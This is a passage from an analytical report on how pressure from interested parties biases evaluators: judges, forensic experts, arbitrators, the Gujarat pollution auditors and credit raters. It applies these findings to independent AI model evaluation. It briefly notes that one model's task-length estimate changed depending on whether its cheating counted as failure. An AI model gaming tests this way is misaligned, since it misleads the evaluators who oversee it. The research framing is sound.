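Berdejó and Yuchtman came close to isolating the effect of incentives by comparing the same judges across terms. Judges who were about to retire had given longer sentences near elections in earlier terms, but did not do so in their final term, when they no longer needed votes. This is the best evidence in this section that security itself reduces such shifts, and it suggests that a single non-renewable term could work in much the same way. However, a final-term judge may still want another post afterwards, as the Supreme Court contenders did.

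Appointment followed by periodic reappointment is a weaker form of security. Virginia's estimate in the table is negative, but its interval includes a moderate rise. Huber and Gordon also warn that judges might respond to review by a governor or a commission as they respond to voters. Someone who studied only sentence lengths before elections could miss a judge who was trying to please the legislature.

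The effect of selection is harder to isolate. When a state changes how it chooses judges, those picked under the old and new rules can sit on the same court under the same incentives, so a difference between them would point to selection. Dippel and Poyker also cite research by Claire Lim suggesting that the pressure of re-election can deter highly qualified judges. But a highly qualified judge may still yield to pressure.

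It is unclear whether partisan or non-partisan elections better protect judges from pressure. Lim and colleagues found that only judges in non-partisan elections responded to newspapers. Dippel and Poyker found some evidence of stronger electoral cycles in states with partisan elections, and they cite work on Kansas that found cycles in districts with partisan elections but not in those with retention votes.

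### What random assignment can do

Many courts assign cases to judges by lottery. This stops lawyers from choosing a friendly judge and judges from picking high-profile cases before an election.

Even when cases are assigned at random, a judge's sentences can still shift as an election approaches. In Philadelphia, the court randomly assigns serious cases among judges who have finished their first two or three years, though slow judges with large backlogs get slightly fewer. Huber and Gordon found that the effect of an approaching election was still large and statistically significant there. If one of ten judges is facing a vote and adds three months to each sentence, random assignment gives every defendant the same one-in-ten chance of the extra time, but it does not reduce the total extra prison time.

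Similarly, a lottery that matched evaluators with AI developers would prevent a developer from choosing the most lenient evaluator. But if all the evaluators feared losing access to models, they would still have that fear whichever developers they were assigned.

### When responsiveness is legitimate

The strongest objection to treating these shifts as a failure is that elected judges are supposed to respond to voters. Sentencing law leaves judges a lot of discretion, and a judge's own views on how to use it are not obviously more correct than the public's. Berdejó and Yuchtman cite surveys from 1972 to 2006 in which 83% of Americans thought local courts were not harsh enough. On this view, judges give the right sentences just before an election and depart from their duty early in the term, when voters are paying less attention.

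Evidence suggests that judges respond to what voters want and don't simply become harsher under pressure. Boston and Silveira found in *The Electoral Connection in Court* that judges from liberal districts became more lenient after North Carolina changed from statewide to local judicial elections in 1996. *Prosecutor Politics* (2021) describes a related trend among elected prosecutors, whose election-year increase in prison admissions shrank between 1986 and 2006 as the public became less punitive.

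The researchers who discovered the cycles do not claim that longer sentences are mistakes. Berdejó and Yuchtman say they cannot tell whether sentences are closer to the ideal at the beginning of a term or at the end. Huber and Gordon think some people may accept less consistent sentences in exchange for judges who partly represent the public.

Harsher sentencing near elections is hard to defend, even if voters are entitled to harsher sentences. Two people who commit the same robbery in the same county, with the same law and the same voters, receive different sentences because one came to court nearer to an election. If the public wants robbers to serve 10% longer, the legislature can lengthen sentences for all of them.

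The public demand for harsher sentences may also be poorly informed. Huber and Gordon describe an experiment by Julian Roberts and Loretta Edwards in which people read about a real sentence. Almost everyone who read a newspaper account thought the sentence was too lenient, but far fewer of those who read a detailed account of the court proceedings did. A judge who follows opinion based on news reports may therefore give voters sentences they would not have wanted if they had sat through the trial.

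Whether a shift in a judge's decisions is an error or reflects a public mandate depends first on the question the judge is answering. Voters have no authority over whether a defendant committed a robbery, so any shift there is an error. Dippel and Poyker found no significant link between approaching elections and the chance of conviction, which is mildly reassuring, though juries and plea bargains settle most questions of guilt. The public does have a legitimate say in how severely to punish robbery, because that is partly a question of values. Even then, a shift seems to reflect a mandate only if the public's wishes reached the judge through a rule that she could state openly and apply to every similar case.

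The same distinction applies to public pressure on AI evaluators. Whether a model can build a working exploit is a question of fact, and public worry or impatience should not change the answer. An elected government has a better claim than a testing organisation to decide how much hacking ability society should tolerate in a product on general sale, because that is a question of values. This part of the comparison with judges is fairly secure, because it depends on the difference between the two questions and not on how much judges shift under pressure.

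AI evaluators often have to answer both questions at once. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11 hours or more than 270, depending on whether METR counted cheating as failure, and it couldn't settle that choice from facts about the model. A government could legitimately ask for a stricter scoring rule before the test if the rule applied to every developer. If it asked after seeing one company's results, the evaluator would be in much the same position as a judge in an election year.

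## Do opposing pressures cancel out?

Judges facing re-election feel most of their pressure from one direction, but AI evaluators may face pressure from one side to pass a model and from another to fail it. These pressures won't necessarily cancel out. Economists have given serious reasons why rivals who want opposite verdicts can lead a judge to the right one, but those reasons concern the evidence that rivals present, and rivals can also use money, access and public anger.

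### How rivals can bring out evidence

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when a decision-maker can learn the truth from people who care about the result. In their model, a party can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests, and the evaluator knows that it ran ten and counts each missing result as a failure. The developer will show every pass, since hiding one would make the model look worse. If the model passed nine tests, the developer will show those nine, and the evaluator will learn the true score without any help from critics.

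This fails if the evaluator doesn't know how many tests there were, or takes the developer's selection at face value. A critic who has the same ten results and wants the model to fail can then help, because he will produce the missing failure himself and even a naive evaluator will see all ten results. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough to protect a naive decision-maker. It works when the parties' interests are so opposed that, whenever partial evidence would lead to the wrong decision, someone with the rest of the evidence wants to correct it.

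In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) considered how to get anyone to look for evidence in the first place. They assumed that an investigator's reward can depend only on the final decision. If one investigator searches on behalf of both sides and finds evidence for each, the findings offset each other and the status quo survives, just as if he had found nothing. Rewarding him for keeping the status quo would therefore pay him to be idle. Rewarding him for changing it would discourage him from looking further once he had found evidence for one side. With an advocate for each side, the decision-maker can pay each for winning, so both have a reason to search.

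Gentzkow and Kamenica found that more competition among persuaders never reduces the information they reveal, whether the competition comes from adding persuaders, preventing collusion or making their aims more opposed. In their model, though, any persuader can add to what the others have disclosed.

Rivalry is most likely to help when the evaluator can verify the evidence, both sides have comparable resources for finding it, and the evaluator is ready to doubt a party that withholds information.

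### When one side holds the evidence

AI developers usually control the evidence about an unreleased model, including its training data, its test logs and the model itself. Critics can argue that a danger is likely, but they can't run the test that would show it. More critics would therefore increase the pressure on the evaluator without giving it more evidence.

An evaluator who compensates by assuming the worst about whatever the developer withholds can fail a model with clean results, because developers also have honest reasons to withhold things, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping an attack method from spreading. Ignoring redactions may let a dangerous model pass, since a developer with alarming results can redact the same security details as one with clean results. Readers of METR's heavily redacted October assessment of Anthropic have the same problem.

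The fail side can have the same advantage. A government agency might want to delay a model because of classified intelligence about how attackers use it, and the developer could not check or answer that intelligence.

### Answering to two audiences

The economic models assume a judge who wants to get the answer right. Psychologists have studied what people do when they must also justify their answer to others. In a 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people who know their audience's view tend to move toward it. People think more self-critically when they don't know the audience's view and learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves.

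An evaluator between a developer and its critics knows both sides' views and cannot agree with both. Green, Visser and Tetlock studied this situation in *Coping with Accountability Cross-Pressures* (2000). In some conditions, people worked out complex compromises that took account of each side's reasons. In others, they put off the decision or tried to pass it to someone else.

A complex compromise suits questions of value better than questions of fact. Delay favors one side or the other, depending on the default. It helps the pass side if a developer can release a model unless the evaluator objects, and the fail side if release needs the evaluator's approval. The experiments are moderately good evidence that an AI evaluator under pressure from both sides might become evasive, but they can't show how often, since people in a laboratory have little to lose by offending either audience.

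### Experts hired by opposing sides

Courts in many countries let each side hire its own expert. Adversarial allegiance occurs when an expert's opinion drifts toward the side that hired them. In real cases it is hard to tell whether this has happened, because lawyers can choose experts who already agree with them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that field studies have found partisan patterns in experts' work but can't explain them.

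Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, separated the two explanations by deceiving their participants. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the files of sex offenders, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the experts first attended a two-day workshop on the tests used to assess such offenders. Weeks later, each met a real attorney and scored the same four files, which seemed to be part of a large batch of cases.

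The experts scored each offender on two standard instruments, the Static-99R, which estimates the risk of reoffending, and the PCL-R, which measures psychopathic traits and leaves more to the scorer's judgement. Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. The difference was clearer on the PCL-R. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. With a difference that large, if scores on both sides follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if allegiance had no effect.

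Not every expert showed the bias, and those who did may not have known it. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that Murrie and Boccaccini later sent participants their scores for comparison, but that the scores did not persuade participants they were vulnerable to bias.

A judge who hears one expert from each side can average out their bias only if both experts drifted equally far. The experiment can't show whether they did, because it compared the two sides with each other and not with a neutral group. A 6-point gap could mean 3 points of drift on each side, or 6 on one and none on the other.

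Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, did include a neutral group. They recruited 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany who knew how to assess a witness's credibility. Each participant read a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, and then the same ambiguous file on an alleged case of child sexual abuse. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants also listed the evidence they found most compelling, which Otzipka and Volbert scored from −1 (all favourable to the defence) to +1 (all favourable to the alleged victim). Those hired by the defence scored 0.19 lower than those hired by the victim's lawyer, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

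The people hired by the court scored between the other two groups on this measure, but did not differ significantly from either. Their letter had stressed the evidence on both sides, and they rated the case 13 points harder on a 100-point scale than the defence's experts did. Hearing both sides may have made them less comfortable with a one-sided reading. It can't have made them more accurate, because the case had no right answer. The letters from the two parties also argued their positions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of loyalty from that of ordinary persuasion.

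Half of the participants had used a structured method, comparing each piece of evidence with several competing explanations. The method made no significant difference to their ratings or to the evidence they chose. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier sets of experiments that used the same materials. Allegiance appeared in only one set, and asking people to consider both sides did not remove it there.

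Allegiance is therefore a risk, but it does not always occur. AI auditors hired by a developer or campaign group probably face the same risk of leaning towards their client, since they too make professional judgements for a client they know. If the German result holds up, it may be necessary to check which evidence an auditor's report emphasises as well as its conclusion.

### Arbitrators whom both sides appoint

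International arbitration builds opposing allegiances into the panel. Typically, each party appoints one of the three arbitrators, and the third presides. In *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, Puig and Strezhnev (2017) gave professional arbitrators a short hypothetical dispute and asked how the parties should share its costs. They randomly told some arbitrators that a party had appointed them and told the others that they would not know who had appointed them. Puig reports in Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* that, among 266 participants, those told a party had appointed them were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other party pay.

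Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator*, accepts that the result is important but warns against basing reforms on it, because answering a survey is very different from working on a case for two or three years. She also cites a criticism by Susan Franck and colleagues that the study did not account for actual practice, in which investors who win against states usually recover their costs, while states that win often don't.

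Rogers also points out that between 78% and 84% of tribunals in investor-state disputes are unanimous, which would be surprising if appointees always fought for their side. According to a study by Albert Jan van den Berg, which Rogers criticises, arbitrators who dissent nearly always do so in favour of the party that appointed them. Unanimity might mean that allegiance seldom matters, or that the appointees compromised in private. For example, one may agree that her side should lose in exchange for lower damages.

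Even if the two appointees canceled each other out, the presiding arbitrator would be left to decide alone. Rogers instead defends party appointments because an appointee can act as a devil's advocate and stop a friendly panel from agreeing too soon. That benefit comes from the appointee's objections, so it does not require the two appointees to be equally biased.

### Arbitrators whom either side can reject

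In many American disputes, the parties choose from a list of arbitrators, and each can strike out names it dislikes. An arbitrator who wants more work must therefore avoid offending either side. Orley Ashenfelter and other economists argued that this makes arbitrators "statistically exchangeable", meaning that those who remain decide much as their colleagues would, because the parties eliminate anyone known to be partial. *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?* (Klement and Neeman, 2013) reports that several studies, including *Arbitrator Behavior* (Ashenfelter, 1987), found no consistent bias. This is probably the best real example of opposing pressures holding each other in check. However, agreement among arbitrators shows only that they share a standard, which could be wrong.

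The balance also depends on both sides knowing which evaluators to reject. In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025) studied about 5,000 disputes between American investors and their financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. A regulator draws up a random list of arbitrators, and the brokerage firm and the customer have the same right to strike names. But firms appear in many cases and often keep private rankings of arbitrators, while most customers appear only once.

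Industry-friendly arbitrators were 50% more likely to be chosen from the list than consumer-friendly ones. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less in the median case. Customers did better when their lawyer specialised in arbitration.

Arbitrators may also adapt by leaning toward the firms, which every arbitrator has some reason to do because firms notice unfavourable rulings and customers don't. Egan and colleagues estimate from a model that choosing arbitrators without the parties' input would raise the average award by about $60,000. They attribute roughly 60% of this to the firms' better use of strikes and 40% to the whole pool's lean toward firms, which even a well-informed customer cannot avoid. In the same model, giving each side more strikes or doubling arbitrators' pay would lower awards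 further, because arbitrators would have more reason to please the firms.

These last figures depend on the model's assumptions, but evidence from a rule change supports the general account. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in a draft of the same paper, found that the firms' advantage fell by more than half after a 2007 reform reduced the number of names each party could strike.

AI developers resemble the brokerage firms in this respect because they deal with the same few evaluators repeatedly and see their unpublished work. So giving a civil-society group an equal vote on who evaluates a model might do little unless the group also knew how each evaluator had behaved before. The brokerage evidence gives moderately strong support for the direction of this effect in AI evaluation, but its dollar estimates don't apply there.

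### When a balanced record rewards mistakes

Klement and Neeman show why publishing each arbitrator's record to remedy ignorance could backfire. In their model, an arbitrator earns a fee *b* for each case and gets satisfaction worth 1 from each correct decision. Each party may veto one arbitrator from a list of three. The parties can see who won an arbitrator's last case but not who deserved to win.

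Consider an arbitrator whom employees suspect of favouring employers. Her current case should go to the employer, but ruling that way would confirm the suspicion and cost her the next job. Her choices are worth

- 1, if she decides correctly now and is not hired again;
- *b* + 1, if she decides wrongly now, is hired again, and decides the next case correctly.

The arbitrator does better by mistakenly ruling against her suspected bias. As the fee rises, more arbitrators who would prefer to be accurate rule this way. In this model, a veto without published records screens out the most suspect arbitrators and makes correct decisions more likely than random assignment does. Publishing records improves accuracy further when fees are small, but can reduce it when fees are large. The mistakes resemble compensating calls in sport, except that the arbitrator makes them to protect her career.

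The model is an argument about incentives, not a measurement of how arbitrators behave. It depends on the parties seeing only wins and losses. An AI evaluator could weaken the incentive by publishing its evidence and reasoning, so readers could tell a deserved run of passes from a lenient one.

A lopsided record can be innocent, too. In New Jersey, the law required arbitration when police unions and towns couldn't agree on pay. Under one version, called final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator had to choose one side's offer without changing it. Ashenfelter and Bloom (1983), in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, assumed that an arbitrator picks whichever offer is closer to the rise she considers fair. She therefore chooses the employer's offer when

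fair rise < (employer's offer + union's offer) / 2.

Suppose the arbitrator thinks 7% is fair and the employer offers 5%. The union wins if it asks for 8%, which is closer to 7% than the employer's offer, but loses if it asks for 10%, which is further away. Ashenfelter and Bloom studied New Jersey pay disputes, in which unions won a high proportion of cases. They concluded that the arbitrators were impartial and that the unions had been more cautious in what they asked for. Kong, Silveira and Tang also studied New Jersey pay disputes and found that aversion to risk weakens a party's position even though it makes the party more likely to win. Similarly, developers who submit only their safest models would get a high pass rate from an honest evaluator.

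### Splitting the difference

An arbitrator who is free to choose any award could please both sides a little by settling near the middle. Ashenfelter and Bloom write this kind of compromise as

award = *p* × (arbitrator's own view) + (1 − *p*) × (midpoint of the two offers),

where *p*, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to her own view. Suppose that *p* is one half, she thinks 6% is fair, the employer offers 2% and the union asks for 8%. The midpoint is 5% and the award is 5.5%. If the union had asked for 12%, the award would have been 6.5%, though nothing about the work or the town's finances had changed. The two sides' pressure cancels only if they exaggerate equally.

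The evidence that arbitrators do this is mixed. Klement and Neeman cite one early study that found no such tendency and another whose results fitted it but had another possible explanation. More recent research has found no support for it. Ashenfelter and Bloom found that arbitrators applied the same standards whether or not they could compromise, which also suggests that they were mostly following their own view.

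When a critic calls a flaw critical and the developer calls it minor, an AI evaluator might also be tempted to compromise by rating it "moderate", which would be right only if the evidence supported that rating. Forcing the evaluator to choose between the two positions isn't obviously better. Kong and colleagues found that free-form arbitration conveyed less information from the parties than final-offer arbitration but still performed better, because arbitrators could choose a suitable award.

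### How a zero average can hide wrong verdicts

Suppose an evaluator scores many AI systems whose true scores are spread evenly from 40 to 60, and passes those it scores at 50 or higher. In half the cases, chosen without regard to the true score, the pass side is stronger and net pressure adds 4 points. In the other half, the fail side is stronger and net pressure subtracts 4 points.

When pressure adds 4 points, systems with true scores from 46 to just under 50 pass although they should fail. Those scores cover 4 points of a 20-point range, so 20% of the verdicts in these cases are wrong. When pressure subtracts 4 points, systems with true scores from 50 to just under 54 fail although they should pass, which is again 20%. A fifth of all verdicts are therefore wrong, even though the average shift is zero. The overall pass rate doesn't reveal these errors, because 70% of systems pass in the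 half where pressure adds points and 30% pass in the other half, giving the same 50% as an evaluator under no pressure.

| Net pressure | Average shift | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in any case | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| +4 in every case | +4 | 20% | 0% |
| +4 in half the cases, −4 in the other half | 0 | 10% | 10% |

The alternating pressure leaves as many wrong verdicts as constant pressure from the pass side, but half of them are false fails instead of false passes. That could still be an improvement if false passes do more damage.

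Pressures cancel properly only when they are equally strong in the same case. Even if they are equal on average, they will usually differ from case to case. Suppose each side's pressure averages *m* points and varies with a standard deviation of *s*, independently of the other side's. The average squared shift, a measure that gives large shifts more weight, is

- *m*² + *s*² with only one side pressing;
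- 2*s*² with both sides pressing.

Adding an opponent therefore reduces the typical shift only if *s* is smaller than *m*. With *m* = 4 and *s* = 3, the figure falls from 25 to 18. If *s* is 5 instead, it rises from 41 to 50, because the unpredictability the second side adds outweighs the bias it removes.

Pressure from the two sides may not be independent. A flagship model attracts lobbying from its developer and attention from critics, so the two may roughly match. A minor update or an obscure customer's system may matter to its developer but be unknown to critics. If so, opposing pressure will be least reliable in cases that get little public attention.

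### When opposition helps

Opponents are most useful when they correct each other's mistakes about the same system. The evaluator can check both sides' claims and may reach a better verdict than either side wanted. This works only if both sides have access to the model, or at least to the test records, and the evaluator sets its pass mark before the argument starts.

Opposing pressures help much less when they take the form of threats. If a developer threatens to withdraw access and a donor threatens to withdraw funds, the evaluator learns nothing about the model from either threat. The evaluator would be safer without the threats, even if they happened to balance.

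Complaints from both sides are weak evidence that an evaluator got it right, though evaluators sometimes cite them as a sign of this. Suppose the fail side wants a score of 30 and the pass side wants 70. Any score in between will disappoint both, so if the true score is 45, they will complain about a mistaken 55 as readily as about a correct 45. Interested parties may also complain about a verdict they privately accept, in the hope of a better one next time.

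Complaints from both sides are weak evidence that a verdict is correct. Suppose an evaluator is right 80% of the time, and that both sides complain about 90% of its correct verdicts and 85% of its wrong ones. Learning that both have complained about a verdict raises the chance that it is correct from 80% to about 81%. An evaluator that tried to attract complaints from both sides would do worse still, because either side could shift the midpoint between their positions by demanding more. The content of a complaint is more useful than its source. If a developer identifies a mis-scored test and supplies the log, the evaluator can check the log, whether or not critics have also complained.

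## What changes when a firm no longer picks and pays its own inspector?

An inspector who depends on a firm for work has a reason not to give it bad news. In most industries, the firm chooses and pays its inspector, so researchers can seldom study the alternative. The main exception is a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where four economists and the state's pollution regulator randomly selected about half of 473 industrial plants and changed who hired and paid their environmental auditors.

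### The old system in Gujarat

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat took the state government to court for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The court responded by ordering outside audits of polluting plants, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the system worked. Each plant hired an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a yearly report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years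 in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

Audit prices were so low that many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements. A full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees (about $800), but plants paid an average of 24,000. Auditors and people at the plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000.

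### Four changes at once

The trial covered plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The 240 control plants stayed in the old system. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. This is pooled payment, in which the evaluated party does not pay its own evaluator.
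- Independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

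The researchers calculated accuracy as

score = (average gap for water pollutants + average gap for air pollutants) / 2,

where each gap is the auditor's reading minus the back-check reading, in standard deviations. An auditor whose readings all match the back-checks scores zero. So does one who reports one water pollutant too low and another equally too high, because the gaps keep their signs and cancel.

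Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants without warning the auditors. Duflo and colleagues could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest sign of false reporting was in the figures for suspended particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney gases. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and that 73% of all plants fell in the narrow band between 75% and 100% of the limit.

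Only 19% of back-check readings fell in the band below the limit, and 59% were over the limit. If the original readings had bunched in that band for innocent reasons, the back-checks should have bunched there too. For example, plants may have cleaned their emissions just enough to comply, or officials may have set the limit where most plants could already meet it.

The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a figure just inside the limit than to measure. Some of the false figures therefore reflected neglect and did not benefit the plant.

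The reform reduced the bunching but did not end it. Auditors put 39% of the reformed plants in the band, compared with 14% in the back-checks. The next table covers all the pollutants and shows how much more often, in percentage points, auditors reported a reading within the limit than the back-checks did. The figures are calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

| Pollutants | Old system | Reformed system |
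|---|---|---|
| All | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Water | 27.3 | 10.7 |
| Air | 31.1 | −3.4 |

False reports of compliance (false passes) fell by about 80% overall after the reform. Auditors still passed too many water readings. For air, they were slightly stricter than the back-checks, but that difference could be due to chance.

Duflo and colleagues could check whether more honest firms had volunteered for the reformed plants, because 15 of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked in both groups. Over the whole trial, the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at reformed plants than at control plants. This is unusually direct evidence that the same evaluators reported differently depending on who had hired them and who was checking. A stricter comparison, which also subtracts the back-check reading at each plant, finds a difference in the same direction but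 is too imprecise to be conclusive.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups, including plants that had never filed an audit report. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed audit system, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.41. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the trial, reports a 28% reduction.

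Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the estimate for air was close to zero. A few very dirty control plants also influenced the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the overall estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14. However, those plants had a history of heavy pollution, and the readings were probably genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from plants far above it. Honest reports mattered most to those plants because they expected severe punishment from the regulator. When the regulator's own inspections found readings up to 1.5 times the limit, it warned of closure or ordered the plant's utilities cut off less than 10% of the time. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so more than 70% of the time.

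The researchers also tested whether more government inspections would have worked as well as the audit reform. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a companion report for 3ie, gives preliminary results for plants that retired officials inspected about four times a year instead of twice. The regulator cited these plants for more violations, but their pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The difference between that result and the effect of the audit reform could also be due to chance, so the trial does not show that better audits reduce pollution more than extra inspections do.

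### Which change did the work?

The experiment measured the combined effect of all the changes. It cannot isolate the effect of random assignment, pooled payment or back-checks, because every reformed plant received all three from the start. Duflo and colleagues judged the sample too small to test each separately.

The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it began a year later. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control plants when the bonus started. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more candid, but the comparison is observational because every reformed plant got the bonus at the same time. Two other changes could also have contributed to the jump. The researchers had just shown auditors how their first-year readings scored, and more audit firms had joined the scheme.

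The evidence for back-checks is weaker, and Duflo and colleagues call it tentative. Near the end of the trial, audit firms reported more accurately at control plants if another of their control plants had recently been back-checked. They may have realised that someone could now check their work at these plants too.

Higher pay alone was probably not enough. The reformed audits paid about 21,000 rupees more than the old ones, but taking the measurements cost about 26,000 extra. An auditor who cared only about money could have kept the higher fee and gone on inventing figures, unless he feared being caught.

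The parts also depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors work, even if a central fund paid them. If the regulator assigned auditors but paid them less than an audit costs, they would still have a reason to skip measurements. Without back-checks, an assigned auditor could take a bribe with little risk. These are arguments about incentives, not measured results, but they are good reasons not to credit the whole effect to pooled payment, the part people most often propose copying for AI audits.

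### What the regulator kept

Gujarat began assigning auditors at random and setting their fees across the state in January 2015. According to J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines also required double-checks of auditors' work. But 3ie found that, as of 2019, officials were still reviewing the reports themselves and had not introduced back-checks at the plants. No official explained why, though 3ie suggests a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

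Gujarat therefore adopted a weaker scheme than the one the researchers tested, and the 80% fall in false passes may not apply to it. Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the scheme but changed nothing. Unlike Gujarat, neither state had a system of outside auditors or a court order requiring one.

India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. The Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 require random assignment of auditors to projects and leave fees to later guidelines (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). But an auditor's duties under the same rules include audits assigned by a project's own developer, so it is unclear how much say companies will keep over who audits them.

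### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Until the early 1970s, investors paid for the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P also began charging them, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The increase lowered issuers' interest rates by roughly 0.1 percentage points.

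*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same period and concludes that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting default. A company may share more private information with an agency it has hired, and some of the higher ratings may have been deserved. Both studies are observational, and they measure different things. A payment can buy favourable treatment and also give the evaluator better evidence, a trade-off that AI auditors who work inside a developer also face.

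More recent evidence makes favouritism harder to dismiss. Some loans charge a higher interest rate after certain downgrades of the borrower's credit rating, but not others. Under Disney's $2.25 billion loan in 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A cost nothing, while a further downgrade to A− would have added up to $225,000 a year. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) used these differences to test whether agencies avoid downgrades that would raise interest for the clients who pay them.

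Agencies were 0.67 percentage points (26% of the average rate) less likely to downgrade a client in a given quarter when the downgrade would cost the client one standard deviation more. They were most reluctant when their own rating decided the interest rate and the client was potentially more profitable. The pattern also held within individual loans, whose terms were already fixed, and after a crash in commodity prices, which the affected borrowers could hardly have hidden. This is strong observational evidence of a shift, though weaker than random assignment would provide.

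Penalties did not obviously help. After the 2008 financial crisis, S&P and Moody's reached large settlements with the US government over inflated ratings and again promised that business interests would not influence their work. Herpfer and Maturana found no improvement afterwards in the market they studied.

### Investors have preferences too

Investors also have a stake in ratings, so having them pay instead of borrowers may not fix any inflation that borrower payment causes. An investor who owns a company's bonds gains from a high rating, while one who has bet against the company (a short position) gains from a low one.

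*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (Tang, Peytcheva and Li, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which graduate business students played rating analysts. All the students saw the output of a rating model, but some learned that an important client owned the company's securities, and others learned that the client had bet against them. The first group gave higher ratings than the second. The difference was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated, presumably because the students expected closer scrutiny.

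The students were not professional analysts and had no real client to lose, so the effect may be a different size at an agency. But the conflict itself is real. In 2013, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sanctioned Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, partly for claiming not to know its clients' positions when its staff knew some of them. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, also found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. This suits investors who want high returns but face rules against holding bonds with poor ratings.

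Changing who pays can replace one source of pressure with another. In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) found that neither issuer-paid nor investor-paid ratings were stricter or more accurate overall. Compared with Egan-Jones, which investors pay, issuer-paid S&P was stricter and more accurate, while issuer-paid Fitch was less strict and at best equally accurate. A donor who expects AI to be dangerous resembles an investor who has bet against a company. The comparison is a moderately strong reason to doubt that replacing a developer's money with a critic's would make an AI evaluator neutral.

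Other protections may work without changing who pays. In another experiment, *Evaluating Proposed Remedies for Credit Rating Agency Failures* (Jollineau, Tanlu and Winn, 2014) found that business students gave the highest ratings when the borrower paid and the students did not have to explain departures from a statistical model. Either changing the payer or requiring an explanation lowered the ratings, and doing both lowered them no further. A second agency with different clients may also help. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...* (Xia, 2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones began to cover it. That result is observational, and Egan-Jones may have chosen companies whose S&P ratings were about to improve in quality anyway.

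### Inspecting and rotating financial auditors

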